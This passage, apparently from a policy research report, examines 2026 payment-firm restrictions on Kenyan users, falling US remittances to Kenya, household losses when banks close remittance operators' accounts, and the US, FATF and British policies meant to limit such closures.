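Users also reported failed transfers through Chipper Cash, an African payments company, but nobody has confirmed a general suspension. Money254's *2 Global Payment Platforms Restrict Services for Kenyan Users* lists the crypto exchange Binance among the platforms with restrictions on some Kenyans.

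### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Some coverage went well beyond these facts. *Global firms block Kenya cash transfers in dirty money fears*, an article on the website Ghanamma, said Sendwave and Wise were ending transfers for most of their Kenyan users. The evidence bne IntelliNews relayed consisted only of a message from Sendwave to one customer about the Sendwave wallet and complaints from an unstated number of Wise users.

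The evidence for a money-laundering explanation is circumstantial. The restrictions came close together, Kenya was on two lists, and in July Sendwave came up in a Kenyan court case as one of the platforms that suspects had allegedly used to bring money from the United States. Nobody accused Sendwave of wrongdoing. The investigation concerned 300 million shillings (about $2.3 million), or about 0.2 percent of what Kenya received from the United States in the first half of 2026, but the Somali cases showed that even a few thousand dollars can alarm a bank.

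The grey list seems less likely to be the main cause because Kenya had already been on it for more than two years. Britain had also just dropped its compulsory enhanced checks for grey-listed countries, so the law required less of Wise, a British company, in July than in June. Wise may have decided earlier, or may have been reacting to something about particular customers. Researchers could test the grey-list explanation by checking whether the same firms restricted customers in other listed countries, such as Angola, at about the same time.

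Sendwave's explanation could be true, because a technical fault can last for months. Pingoru's *Luno incident* (2026), a log of service notices from the crypto exchange Luno, records a fault at a payment provider that stopped deposits and withdrawals in Kenya in June. Withdrawals resumed by the end of the month, but Luno did not mark the problem as resolved until 6 October. But a company that expected a short interruption would have little reason to tell customers to withdraw their money.

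Sendwave and Hurupay may have had another reason to restrict service. Both offered products linked to digital dollars, and in 2025 Kenya passed a law requiring crypto businesses to hold a licence. The law could have made such products less attractive to offer, though neither company is known to have cited it.

By early December 2026 neither the firms nor the Central Bank of Kenya appeared to have explained the restrictions any further. The central bank was much more open about a similar dispute in 2022. Its governor at the time, Patrick Njoroge, said publicly that Chipper Cash and another payments company, Flutterwave, had no licence and should not be operating, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya says Flutterwave, Chipper Cash not licensed to operate*. Flutterwave also denied separate claims of financial impropriety in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Kenyan Central Bank Blocks FinTechs Flutterwave,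 Chipper*. The two sides could therefore argue over a stated reason, which Wise customers in 2026 did not have.

### Accounts in Kenya and transfers from abroad

Most of the known restrictions applied to accounts held by people in Kenya, not to transfers from migrants. The two depend on different checks. When the woman in Ohio sends $200 to her mother, the operator verifies the daughter with American documents, and the mobile-money company or bank that pays the mother has already verified her in Kenya, so the mother doesn't need to submit an electricity bill. If the mother opened her own account with a foreign payment company, that company would have to verify her itself, from another continent.

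Sendwave offers both a wallet and ordinary transfers to banks and mobile-money networks. In its app description, it presents the wallet as a place to hold money, earn rewards and receive digital dollars. Only the wallet is known to have stopped in Kenya. The company still listed Kenya as a destination in August, so the daughter could apparently still use the app to pay her mother through M-Pesa, Kenya's largest mobile-money service.

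Other routes also remained. Dawan Africa names M-Pesa Global, WorldRemit, Remitly and Western Union among the channels Kenyans abroad use, and there are no reports that any of them withdrew in 2026. Wise does not appear to have announced an end to transfers from customers abroad to Kenya. Hurupay did close a family remittance route, but it was a young company with a specialised product.

Freelancers in Nairobi had fewer alternatives than families receiving remittances. Their clients may insist on paying through PayPal or into a dollar account, and most remittance apps serve people sending money to relatives, not companies paying invoices. Freelance pay is not a remittance, but losing it can hurt a household just as badly.

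### The fall in money from the United States

Remittances from the United States to Kenya fell sharply in 2026, but the payment firms may not be the cause. In the first half of the year, these remittances fell 12.6 percent, to 152.5 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion), according to Money254's *How Trump's Tax Triggered a Sharp Drop in Money Sent Home* (2026). The American share of all remittances to Kenya fell below half for the first time since 2019. In October, remittances from the United States fell 28.1 percent, to $178.45 million, according to central bank figures reported in The Rio Times' *US Remittances to Kenya Fall 28% in October* (2026). That would be about $70 million less than in October 2025.

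The first of these falls happened almost entirely before the restrictions. Hurupay, Wise and Sendwave acted in July or later, and PayPal's freezes mainly affected people earning money online. The October figure came after all four firms had acted, so the restrictions could explain part of it. But they can't explain why money from other regions was growing, because a Kenyan whose Wise account closed could no longer receive money from London or Dubai either.

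Money254 attributes the fall mainly to a new US tax. Since 1 January 2026, the United States has charged 1 percent on remittances paid for with cash, a money order, a cashier's cheque or something similar. Transfers paid for from a US bank account or with a US-issued debit or credit card are exempt. The operator collects the tax from the sender, who pays an extra $2 on a $200 cash transfer.

If every sender paid in cash and kept the same total budget, the tax would reduce what families receive by about 1 percent. Senders who switched to a card would avoid the tax, and their transfers would still appear in the official figures. For the tax to cause a fall of 12.6 percent, many people would have to stop sending money or move to channels that the central bank can't track, such as cash in a traveller's luggage. Some may have done so, especially if they also feared giving their details to an operator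 while the government was stepping up immigration enforcement.

Money254 also mentions higher inflation and the economic effects of the conflict with Iran. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes, or that show how Kenyans in America paid for their transfers before and after the tax began. It is therefore unknown how large an effect the tax or the firms' restrictions had.

### What filled the gap

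Total remittances fell much less than those from the United States, dropping 3 percent in the first half of the year to 315.75 billion shillings. Since money from the United States fell by about 22 billion, money from everywhere else must have risen by roughly 12 billion, or about 8 percent. Business Daily reported in October that gains from other countries slightly outweighed the American losses over the first nine months. If the two reports count remittances the same way, the total must have grown between July and September, when the restrictions spread. In October, money from other African countries and the United Arab Emirates offset most of the shortfall, according to The Rio Times.

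These gains came from other migrants, not from the same migrants sending their money another way. A mother whose daughter in Ohio sends less gets no help when a security guard in Dubai sends more to his own family.

Some of the shift may also exist only in the statistics. Central banks often record the country a payment came through, which is not always where the sender lives. If an operator moved its settlement from a bank in New York to one in Dubai, money sent from Ohio could be recorded as coming from the United Arab Emirates. It is not known whether any operator serving Kenya did this in 2026.

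### Digital firms in the place of banks

Many people expected digital payment companies to serve customers whom banks had dropped, because these companies have no branches to pay for and software does much of their checking. In an early setback, banks closed 37 accounts belonging to KlickEx, a digital company that sent money to the Pacific islands, after they came to see it as a money-laundering risk, according to Euromoney's *Bank de-risking hits money transfer firms*. KlickEx had opened about 20 of the accounts at HSBC to prepare for an expansion into Africa. It had no known history of trouble with money launderers, but it ended up flying or shipping millions of dollars in cash.

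Banks stopped KlickEx from serving its customers, but in Kenya the digital payment companies restricted their own customers, for reasons similar to a bank's. Suppose a payment company earns 1 percent on the $300 a month that a Kenyan freelancer receives, or $36 a year. If software accepts her utility bill, checking her costs about $1. If she has no such bill and an employee has to spend an hour on her case, at $40, the company loses money on her that year. It would do better to close her account, even though nothing suggests she has done anything wrong. Automation makes most customers cheap to check, but those the software can't verify remain expensive.

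The companies also still depend on banks. An app that gives a Kenyan a dollar account number usually relies on a licensed bank to hold the money. If the bank withdraws, the customer sees only a message from the app. There is no evidence that a bank withdrew from any of the four firms, but outsiders would find this hard to detect.

Other companies were entering the market at the same time. The Central Bank of Kenya first licensed Whizmo in May, according to its *Directory of Authorized Payment Service Providers* (2026). *The Power Behind PawaPay's 3 Billion Mobile-Money Transactions* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that PawaPay, which had processed 3 billion transactions across Africa, obtained a Kenyan licence in September. These arrivals are evidence against a general retreat from Kenya. They may not help the freelancer, though, because a licence to process payments does not oblige a company to offer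 her a dollar account.

No public evidence connects any of the four restrictions with AI-enabled fraud. But AI could make restrictions like PayPal's more common. Software can now forge a utility bill or bank statement cheaply, so companies that rely on such documents may start to demand proof that is harder to fake, such as an entry in an official address register. Customers in countries without such a register would then lose their accounts because of forgery elsewhere.

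## What migrant households lose when a corridor narrows

When a corridor narrows, a family may pay more for each transfer, wait or travel longer to collect it, receive less, or have to trust the money to someone who gives no receipt. Most studies of banks' withdrawal from corridors count correspondent banks, closed accounts or total payments, which are poor measures of these losses. Evidence from households and individual senders is scarcer, and much of it concerns Somalia.

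### What the money pays for

About 220 million migrants and members of diasporas support some 1.1 billion relatives, according to the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), as reported in Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). Senders typically transfer $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year. Families spend about three-quarters of the money on immediate needs such as food, shelter and utilities, and the rest on health care, education, housing, savings and businesses.

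A small fall in remittances could therefore take a large share of the money a family has for school or medicine. Suppose a family receives $200 a month and spends $150 of it on food and rent. If the transfer shrinks by 8 percent, or $16, and the family still spends $150 on food and rent, it loses almost a third of the other $50. No published study appears to have followed the same families through an account closure to see what they gave up.

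The best household data come from the Somali High Frequency Survey, which covered about 6,000 households in 2017 and 2018. The World Bank's *Summary of Chapter 6 Remittances* reports that international remittances averaged $743 a year per household, while average income per person in Somalia was $535. Urban households were the most likely to receive money from abroad and received the largest sums. Few displaced families in settlements received any remittances, so a closure would affect the poorest Somalis mostly by leaving their neighbours and relatives with less to share.

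*Essays on Remittances in Conflict-affected and Fragile States*, a doctoral thesis (Mohamed, 2025), used the survey to compare 1,065 matched pairs of similar families, one receiving remittances and the other not. Recipients spent more on food and other goods and had more savings and livestock, and their children had more schooling. Families that were not poor gained the most.

Matching corrects only for differences that the survey measured. A family that could afford to send a son to Norway was probably better off to begin with, so remittances may explain only part of its advantage. A family that loses its remittances is also in a different position from one that never had them, because it may have taken on debts or school fees that it can no longer pay.

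*Remittances and Vulnerability in Somalia* (Majid, Abdirahman and Hassan, 2018) explains that remittances also give families access to credit. A shopkeeper may let a family take food during the month because he expects payment when the transfer arrives. If it does not arrive, the family owes for food it has already eaten and may get no more on credit. ReliefWeb, a UN information service, says in its summary of the briefing that the uneven distribution of remittances left some communities more vulnerable to the 2011 famine.

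### Higher prices

The World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide* tracks what customers pay in 367 corridors. In the first quarter of 2025, according to figures reproduced by the South African Reserve Bank, sending $200 cost an average of 3.55 percent through online-only operators and 14.55 percent through banks. At those averages, someone who sends $200 a month would pay $29.10 per transfer at a bank instead of $7.10 online. That adds up to $264 more a year, which is more than one month's transfer.

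That is close to the worst case, because most people who lose an online service would try another operator before a bank.

| Old service | New service | Extra cost per year on $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Online-only operator (3.55%) | Average money transfer operator (5.04%) | $36 |
| Average digital service (4.85%) | Average non-digital service (7.16%) | $55 |
| Online-only operator (3.55%) | Bank (14.55%) | $264 |

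These are worldwide averages, and the price in a particular corridor can be very different. The bank average had risen to 14.99 percent by the third quarter of 2025, according to Donnelly's *The $905 Billion Remittance Problem (And Why It's Getting Worse, Not Better)*, a blog post for a company developing a crypto transfer service. If the online price had stayed the same, the yearly gap would have grown to about $275.

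Senders can save on fees by sending larger sums less often. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, citing the same World Bank data, reports that sending $200 from the United States to Lebanon cost $22.56 in the third quarter of 2025, while sending $500 cost $26.37. A migrant who sent $1,000 in two transfers instead of five would save about $60. But the family would have to make each payment last longer, which is hard for people who buy food on credit.

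The price data do not show that account closures made remittances more expensive overall. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* reports that the global average price fell from more than 9 percent in 2009 to around 6 percent today, and attributes much of the recent decline to digital providers. Banks were closing operators' accounts for most of that period. Prices might have fallen further without the closures, especially in the corridors they affected most, but a global average cannot show whether they would have. The average has since stopped falling. It was 6.18 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 6.36 percent two years later.

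### Account closures in Canada and Norway

Mohamed's thesis also contains the most direct evidence on how account closures affect the money migrants send. It draws on records of 7.2 million transfers that 231,394 people made through three Somali operators, Amal Express, Dahabshiil and Taaj, between January 2017 and May 2023. The senders lived in Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States.

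Banks closed or restricted operators' accounts in Canada in 2018 and in Norway in 2019. Mohamed dated each closure to March, the month after the banks announced it. Mohamed then measured how much each person's remittances changed from before that date to after it, and compared this with the change among senders in countries where no closure was happening.

| Period | Amount sent per month | Number of transfers |
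|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 months before | 4–7% higher | 1–2% higher |
| Month of the closure | 8% lower | 3% lower |
| 1 month after | 3% lower | About the same |
| 2 months after | About the same | About the same |
| 3 to 5 months after | 2–3% higher | About the same |
| 6 months after and later | 7% lower | About the same |

All the changes are relative to the month before the closure. Senders cut back at once, but amounts recovered within about two months, perhaps because operators had found other ways to move the money. From the sixth month, people sent money as often as before, but about 7 percent less of it. That figure covers every later month up to 2023, including the pandemic, so the closures may not be the cause of the drop.

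The first fall may have been larger than 8 percent. The month used for comparison was also the month in which the banks announced the closures, and people were already sending less than they had earlier. If they were reacting to the announcement, the full drop was nearer 12 percent. But sending may have been declining for another reason. In Canada the closure also coincided with a fall in the Canadian dollar, which made transfers dearer because Somali operators price them in US dollars. A simpler comparison in the thesis gives a fall of about 6 percent. (The accompanying text puts it at 11 percent, which does not match the estimate.)

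The records have two gaps that distort the measured loss in opposite directions. They include only months in which a person sent something, so someone who could not send at all is left out instead of counted as a zero, which makes the loss look smaller. But if a migrant sent part of the money with a friend who was flying home, the records would show a loss that the family never had.

Senders in Canada averaged $682 a month, though a few large transfers raise that average, and more than three-quarters of transfers in the records were for $200 or less. At the average, an 8 percent cut would cost the senders' relatives about $55 in the first month. If the closures caused the later 7 percent fall, they would cost the relatives more than $570 a year, over twice the gap between an online operator and a bank.

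Migrants seem to protect the money their families live on. Mohamed pooled the closures with currency falls and a jump in living costs, and found that the total sent in transfers of $200 or less fell by about 5 percent in the month of a shock. The total sent in transfers of $12,500 or more fell by about half, though few people made transfers that large and the estimates vary widely. Much of that money was probably meant for houses and businesses and could wait.

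Migrants' own budgets mattered more than banks' decisions. When food and electricity prices jumped in Sweden in December 2022, the amounts migrants there sent home fell by at least a quarter. IFAD warned that deportation and restrictions on work could have similar effects, citing a survey in Guatemala in which 61 percent of returned migrants had been their household's main earner.

### Waiting, travelling and carrying cash

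Besides the fee and exchange rate, a family may have to pay for travel to collect a remittance. More than half of remittances now begin digitally, but IFAD found that only 35 percent of the services measured in 2025 were digital from sender to recipient, so many people still have to collect cash. If a mother's nearest agent closes and the next one is a $4 return bus ride away, she loses 2 percent of a $200 monthly transfer, or $48 a year, which the price data don't include. The family may also pay more to send cash than to send money to a bank account. FXC Intelligence (2026), a data company, compared ten corridors from the United States in February and found that cash payouts cost more than bank transfers.

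There is less evidence on delay. Thunes' *One in 3 Recipients Struggle to Pay for Essentials* (2026) uses a survey to attribute this hardship to friction in the payment system, but Thunes sells payment services and has an interest in reporting a high number. The effect of a delay also depends on its timing. Mohamed notes that Somali migrants send the most at the beginning and end of each month, when families rely on the money. A week's hold then could leave a household without money for food, while the same hold in mid-month might do little harm.

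Account closures can also push operators out of business. Mohamed writes that auditors began to avoid Somali operators as regulators and banks watched them more closely. Most countries required audited annual financial statements, so many operators lost their licences. A migrant whose operator closed might give cash to a traveller or an unlicensed agent. Oxfam's *Hanging by a Thread* warned that Somali families were losing their only formal or transparent channel.

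Informal channels can be cheap and quick, and many migrants trust the person carrying the money more than a bank. They are worse mainly when something goes wrong. If one hand-carried envelope in 100 disappeared, the average loss on a $200 transfer would be $2, much less than the $10 an ordinary operator charges. But the family whose envelope disappears loses a whole month's money and has no company to claim against. When a licensed operator uses couriers, as Somali operators did after losing their accounts, the operator should bear the loss. There seem to be no reliable figures on how often families lose money with either kind of courier.

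Informal transfers also leave no record. The World Bank suggests that lenders could use a record of regular remittances to assess borrowers who have no other credit history. A family that receives its money in a traveller's luggage could not use those remittances to support a loan application.

### Senders who fail the checks

The World Bank also found that senders with a smartphone, a verified digital identity and a linked account can often use cheaper services than others in the same corridor. It singled out rigid identity checks that keep undocumented migrants using cash. If a woman in Ohio who sends $200 a month loses her bank account and moves from an average digital service to an average cash one, she would pay about $55 more a year. The US tax on cash remittances would add $24, for a total of $79 a year, not counting the cost of getting to the counter.

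People with accounts and papers can also have payments refused. Fraud checks look for payments that differ from a customer's usual pattern, and a migrant's unusual payments are often for emergencies. A man who has sent his wife $200 every month for three years may suddenly send $1,000 to a hospital administrator he has never paid before. In the data the software checks, this closely resembles a scam. The transfers that the checks wrongly stop are therefore likely to include those that families need most urgently.

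For larger sums, Somali operators ask for proof of income and the purpose of the transfer, according to Mohamed. A cleaner who is paid in cash may have no payslip to show. If she splits the money into smaller transfers to avoid these questions, she may look like a money launderer.

### Migrants as victims of fraud

The same checks can protect migrants from scammers who pose as immigration officers demanding a fee or clone a relative's voice. Since refund rules rarely cover payments sent abroad, stopping the payment may be the only protection a migrant has. Fraud figures from the FBI and City of London Police do not appear to count migrants separately, and victims without legal status have good reason not to go to the police. The number of migrants whom stricter checks would help is therefore unknown and probably larger than reports suggest.

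In the earlier false-alarm example, an operator's software caught nine $1,000 frauds a year and wrongly stopped about 2,500 honest transfers. The checks saved victims $9,000, or $3.60 for each honest transfer they stopped. By this rough calculation, the checks are worth having if the sender and the family lose less than $3.60 in time and money from the average wrongful stop. A five-minute phone call would probably pass that test, but a second trip to the counter or a missed school-fee deadline would not.

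If AI tripled the amount of fraud and the software caught the same share, the break-even cost would rise to $10.80, which would justify more inconvenience. It may also be reasonable to accept somewhat more inconvenience than the calculation allows, because one person who loses $1,000 may suffer more than 250 people who each lose $4.

But stricter checks may burden some people to protect others. If most victims are migrants, the same community bears the burden and gets the protection. If most are pensioners who have never used the operator before, as in many of the Western Union cases, migrants put up with the delays while other people get most of the protection. The operator could ask more questions of first-time customers than of people who have paid the same relative for years, though that would do less to protect a regular customer who hears a cloned voice.

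### Why totals can hold up while families lose

Remittances have kept growing, which is the main evidence against a serious loss. Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, 94 percent more than in 2016, according to IFAD. Pedro de Vasconcellos, the manager of IFAD's remittance programme, said in September 2026 that the figures did not show a reduction. The value of transfers through the sector barely changed after the Australian closures of 2014 and 2015, and in Kenya money from other countries made up for much of the fall from the United States.

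These totals are good evidence that corridors rarely shut completely. Somali operators found couriers and new banks, and the Canadian and Norwegian records show the same quick recovery. A family in a corridor with several operators is more likely to face a few weeks of disruption than a permanent loss of income.

Smaller losses are much harder to detect in remittance totals. If closures cut remittances by 8 percent for one family in 20 in a country, the national total would fall by 0.4 percent. Remittances worldwide grew by an average of more than 7 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, so a loss of that size would not be visible in the total.

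Somalia's official remittance figures are hard to reconcile with what families report. The central bank recorded $1.45 billion in remittances in 2017. At the $743 a household that families reported, that would be almost two million households, or nearly every household in a country of about 13 million people. The survey did not find remittances to be that widespread. Either families under-reported what they received, or the central bank's total includes a lot of money that was not family support, such as investment by Somalis abroad. If much of the total is investment, the total could rise while families received less.

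*The Geography of Remittances* (Clemens, 2026) estimates how much money moves between each pair of countries. Clemens warns that information on remittances has deteriorated in recent years. If he is right, researchers would now find it harder to tell from official figures whether further account closures had reduced what families receive.

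## Which policy tools limited past withdrawals, and whether they suit fraud

Families lose most when their remittance operator cannot find another bank, so the most useful policies make banks more willing to hold operators' accounts. A government can do this by raising the revenue a bank earns from an account, cutting the cost of monitoring it, reducing the chance or size of a penalty, or making the account more costly to close.

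Governments have mostly tried to reduce banks' fear of penalties. That wouldn't reduce the costs AI-enabled fraud would add, such as refunds and handling alerts and complaints. But because victims report fraud, some tools that did little for Somali operators may work better against fraud.

### Telling banks to judge each customer

US regulators issued joint guidance on money transfer operators' accounts in 2005, and FinCEN repeated the main points in 2014. Under this guidance, banks did not have to know an operator's individual customers and were not to treat every operator as equally risky. The FATF gives governments similar advice. A bank that trusted these statements would spend less on monitoring and consider a penalty less likely.

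The best evidence on whether banks trusted the guidance comes from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO surveyed a representative sample of US banks for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019). Of the 86 that replied and had operators as customers, 40 had closed at least one operator's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Some of these closures were consistent with the guidance because the bank was judging an individual customer, such as an operator that had failed to supply information the bank needed. Other banks cited compliance costs or extra attention from regulators. The survey can't show how many accounts banks would have closed without the guidance, but closures were still common about ten years after it first appeared.

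Banks doubted that examiners would follow the guidance. In eight discussion groups, some examiners told GAO that they did not know how much checking to expect of a bank that served operators. Their manual mentioned visits to an operator's premises but did not explain what a visit should cover. Some bankers reported that examiners had asked about operators' individual customers, although the regulators had written that banks did not need to know them. Even banks that accepted the guidance had little reason to act on it. According to GAO's *Banking at the Border, Money Laundering, and “Derisking”* (2018), several were reluctant to take on extra costs for customers that brought in little profit.

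GAO wanted regulators to study whether their own rules were driving the closures. It was still pressing the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to do so in April 2020, according to the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits. Regulators trained their examiners between 2020 and 2022, and GAO marked its 2019 recommendations as implemented. That status reflects the training and doesn't show whether banks kept accounts open.

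The regulators also issued a series of joint statements. In August 2020 they said that isolated or technical violations would not generally lead to enforcement. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021), GAO asked associations of banks, operators and charities about these efforts. The associations did not yet know whether access to accounts had improved, and they still worried that examinations did not reflect the guidance.

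A similar statement about fraud could help a bank like the one left with a $6,000 margin after fraud triples. A small rise in the estimated chance of a penalty would wipe out that margin, and a regulator could prevent the rise by promising not to penalise a bank merely because its client's customers had been deceived. But the promise would not pay for staff to answer complaints, and banks have learned to watch what examiners do rather than rely on what regulators say.

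### Relying on state examiners

Most US states license and inspect money transfer operators. The Money Remittances Improvement Act, which Congress passed in 2014, let federal authorities rely on those inspections instead of repeating them. Supporters hoped this would also reassure banks, but Merchants Bank closed its Somali clients' accounts six months later.

The law changed what federal examiners could rely on, but banks still had to satisfy their own examiners. Several bankers told GAO in 2021 that they knew little about the quality of state inspections or how much it varied, so the inspections did not replace any of the banks' own checks. That year, state regulators began a single joint examination for firms operating in 40 or more states, which would exclude an operator with a few shops in Minneapolis.

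State supervision could be more useful to banks if it also measured fraud. A bank can't learn from an inspection every year or two where an operator's money ended up in Somalia, but a state could collect fraud complaints every month and publish each operator's rate, much as the FTC ordered Western Union to count complaints by location. A bank could then see that its client's rate was, say, 0.02 percent and close only the accounts of operators well above that. The figures would omit victims who never complain, and an operator that made complaining difficult would look safer than it was.

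### The 2023 strategy and the rule that followed

Congress ordered the Treasury to produce a strategy against de-risking, and the Treasury released it on 25 April 2023. The strategy focused on smaller money services businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents. Elizabeth Rosenberg, then an assistant secretary, presented it to officials from five other countries in May 2023 (Rosenberg (2023)).

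The Treasury named profitability as the main reason banks dropped these customers. Davis Polk objected in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that this understated the government's part, because compliance costs and the risk of enforcement often made the accounts unprofitable. According to Thomson Reuters, banks had also told the Treasury that they tended to avoid customers that could expose them to action by regulators or the police.

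The recommendations included better training for examiners, an updated manual for inspecting operators, and work on digital identity. The Treasury conceded that they probably would not transform the situation, at least individually. Davis Polk thought the most important recommendation was a rule requiring banks to build the government's list of priority crimes into their compliance programmes. Banks could then spend less on low-risk customers, but only if examiners accepted the cuts.

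FinCEN proposed a rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in July 2024. Commenters complained that banks could still be penalised for moving staff away from low-risk work. In April 2026 FinCEN withdrew the proposal and replaced it with *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). Under the new proposal, regulators could take serious action against a bank with a properly designed programme only for "significant or systemic" failures in running it. Federal bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before acting. FinCEN hopes this will make banks less likely to close accounts under pressure, and cites a 2020 law that makes remittances a key policy goal.

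Banks were still waiting for a final rule when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on the subject on 10 September. Under the proposal, the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it, so it could not protect a bank before September 2027. The strategy's most important recommendation would therefore have taken more than four years to come into force.

The new threshold could matter if banks trusted it, since halving the chance of a penalty would make the loss-making account in the original example profitable again. However, Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* notes that the consultation requirement would not bind state agencies, and that a later administration could use FinCEN's larger role to enforce more strictly. Prosecutors would also keep their own powers. On 30 June 2026 EagleBank signed a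 non-prosecution agreement over its wilful failure to set up an effective anti-money-laundering programme, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

A surge in fraud could make the proposal harmful to operators. Banks would have to update their programmes promptly when they learned of a significant change in risk, and direct more resources to higher-risk customers. FinCEN gives the example of a bank that keeps treating a type of customer as low-risk after its own tests show otherwise. That bank's programme would not count as reasonably designed, and the protection would not apply. If AI-enabled fraud began to pass through operators, a bank would have to spend more on monitoring them or close their accounts.

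### Grey-listing and the FATF's 2025 changes

Official labels such as the grey list can affect payments even when no rule requires banks to leave. In a 2016 paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used SWIFT data to show that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

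Neither study measured remittances. Capital inflows are mostly investment and lending, and SWIFT may record a remittance operator's daily settlement as a single message. A listing could still affect families if it led a correspondent bank to drop their local bank. The studies are better evidence that banks and investors avoid listed countries than of how much less migrants send home.

In February 2025 the FATF revised its standards so that governments must allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is low, instead of merely permitting them. Measures must now be "proportionate" to the risk instead of "commensurate" with it. These changes could lower monitoring costs. A government could, for example, let an operator accept a single identity document for transfers of $200. But national regulators must first change their own rules, and banks must believe that examiners will accept the simpler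 checks. Wise still restricted Kenyan accounts a month after Britain repealed its compulsory checks for grey-listed countries.

The FATF's other revision, in June 2025, covers payment transparency and was partly aimed at fraud. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, firms must pass on standard details, including the sender's name, address and date of birth. They must also have ways of detecting payments that go to the wrong person, such as comparing the recipient's name with the name on the account. The FATF gave countries until the end of 2030 to prepare.

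Most remittances fall below the threshold. It also leaves out many scams, because a scammer could split a payment of $1,100, the average lottery loss in Western Union's records, in two. A bank would see more detail on the larger payments, but the extra data could raise its costs. If the bank knows who the senders are, a regulator may ask why it didn't check them.

### A right to an account

In 2013 Dahabshiil had to argue that Barclays held a dominant position in the market. Since January 2018, payment firms in Britain have had a more direct claim under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require banks to give them access to account services on an objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory basis. The access must be broad enough for the firm to operate unhindered, and a bank that refuses or withdraws it must give the regulator its reasons. European Union countries had to adopt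 the same principle under a 2015 directive.

The right appears to have had limited effect. During the pandemic, at least two years after the British rule took effect, the Anti-Tribalism Movement reported that many Somali operators in Britain still could not open accounts. No regulator appears to have published how many accounts the rule saved. A bank can still refuse an operator on objective grounds, and high cost relative to revenue may be one. Even the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a stricter law, which would have limited the grounds for refusing a payment firm, allowed refusal when compliance costs were disproportionately high.

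Such a right might be easier to enforce in fraud cases because reported fraud can be measured. A bank could publish a rule that it will keep any operator whose reported fraud stays below, for example, 0.05 percent of the money it sends. If the bank dropped an operator at 0.02 percent, the operator could show a regulator that the bank had broken its own rule. An operator accused of carrying an unknown amount of terrorist money has no comparable figure to show.

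Banks object that the law would make them serve customers they can't monitor profitably. They could technically comply while charging fees that small operators can't pay. The right also applies only within Britain, so a British court can't order a correspondent bank in New York or a payout bank in Nairobi to handle the money.

### Longer notice and stated reasons

Britain has also made it harder for banks and payment firms to close accounts abruptly. HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require them to give 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract, explain their reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand, and tell the customer how to complain. The rules cover contracts made on or after 28 April 2026.

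| Closure or rule | Notice |
|---|---|
| Merchants Bank, 2015 | 10 days |
| Sunrise Community Banks, 2011 | About two weeks |
| Barclays, 2013 | 60 days |
| British contracts made before 28 April 2026 | At least two months, if the contract allows termination |
| British contracts made since then | At least 90 days |

After Sunrise left, most of the Somali operators interviewed took several weeks to several months to replace their accounts, so 90 days' notice would have been long enough for some of them. Notice mainly limits the damage by giving an operator time to find another bank before customers' transfers stop. It doesn't change whether the account is worth keeping, except that the bank has to serve the customer a little longer. Written reasons may help more, because a bank that has to explain its decision must at least look at the customer, and an operator that learns what went wrong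 can fix it or show the next bank that its own conduct was not the problem.

These protections have large gaps. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) confirms that a bank and a business customer can agree to leave the rules out of their contract, unless the customer is a charity or a very small firm. A bank could make this opt-out a condition of opening an operator's account. The Treasury expects the amendment to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years and to give consumer and business confidence a "minor to negligible" boost.

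Fraud is one of the exceptions. A bank need not give any notice or explanation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the account has been, is being or will be used in connection with a serious crime. The first draft required reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered the test to suspicion after the industry objected that belief was too hard to meet. One stolen payment through an operator's account could be enough to meet the lower test. The exception makes sense for a mule, who would use 90 days' warning to empty the account. For an operator with thousands of honest customers, a better rule would let the bank block the suspect payment at once but still require notice before it closed the account.

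### Measures against political closures

In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against what he called "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning refusing or dropping customers because of their politics, their religion, or lawful business that the bank disfavoured for political reasons. Earlier that year, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had told examiners to stop assessing banks on reputational risk, which removed one of the pressures that operators had described to the World Bank.

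These measures make closing an account more expensive. A bank losing $10,000 a year on an operator's account would keep it if it expected closure to cost more than that in investigations and legal fees. But a bank that drops an operator because monitoring costs too much, or because its customers have been defrauded, has not acted on political grounds, so the order gives most remittance operators little protection. Fraud is an especially plausible non-political reason for closing an account.

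Banks also face pressure in the opposite direction. Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, reported that the June 2026 guidance on customers without legal status left banks, especially smaller ones, unsure what regulators expected. A bank could fear investigation both for closing a migrant's account and for missing suspicious activity in it. A large bank can hire lawyers to help it manage both risks, while a small one may avoid taking on such customers.

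### Name checks and short holds

Tools for reducing fraud work differently, because they stop particular payments and leave the customer's account open. They can lower the bank's refunds, complaints and risk of a penalty. Their effect depends heavily on who applies them. An operator can stop one $1,000 transfer, while a bank that holds the operator's daily settlement delays everyone's money.

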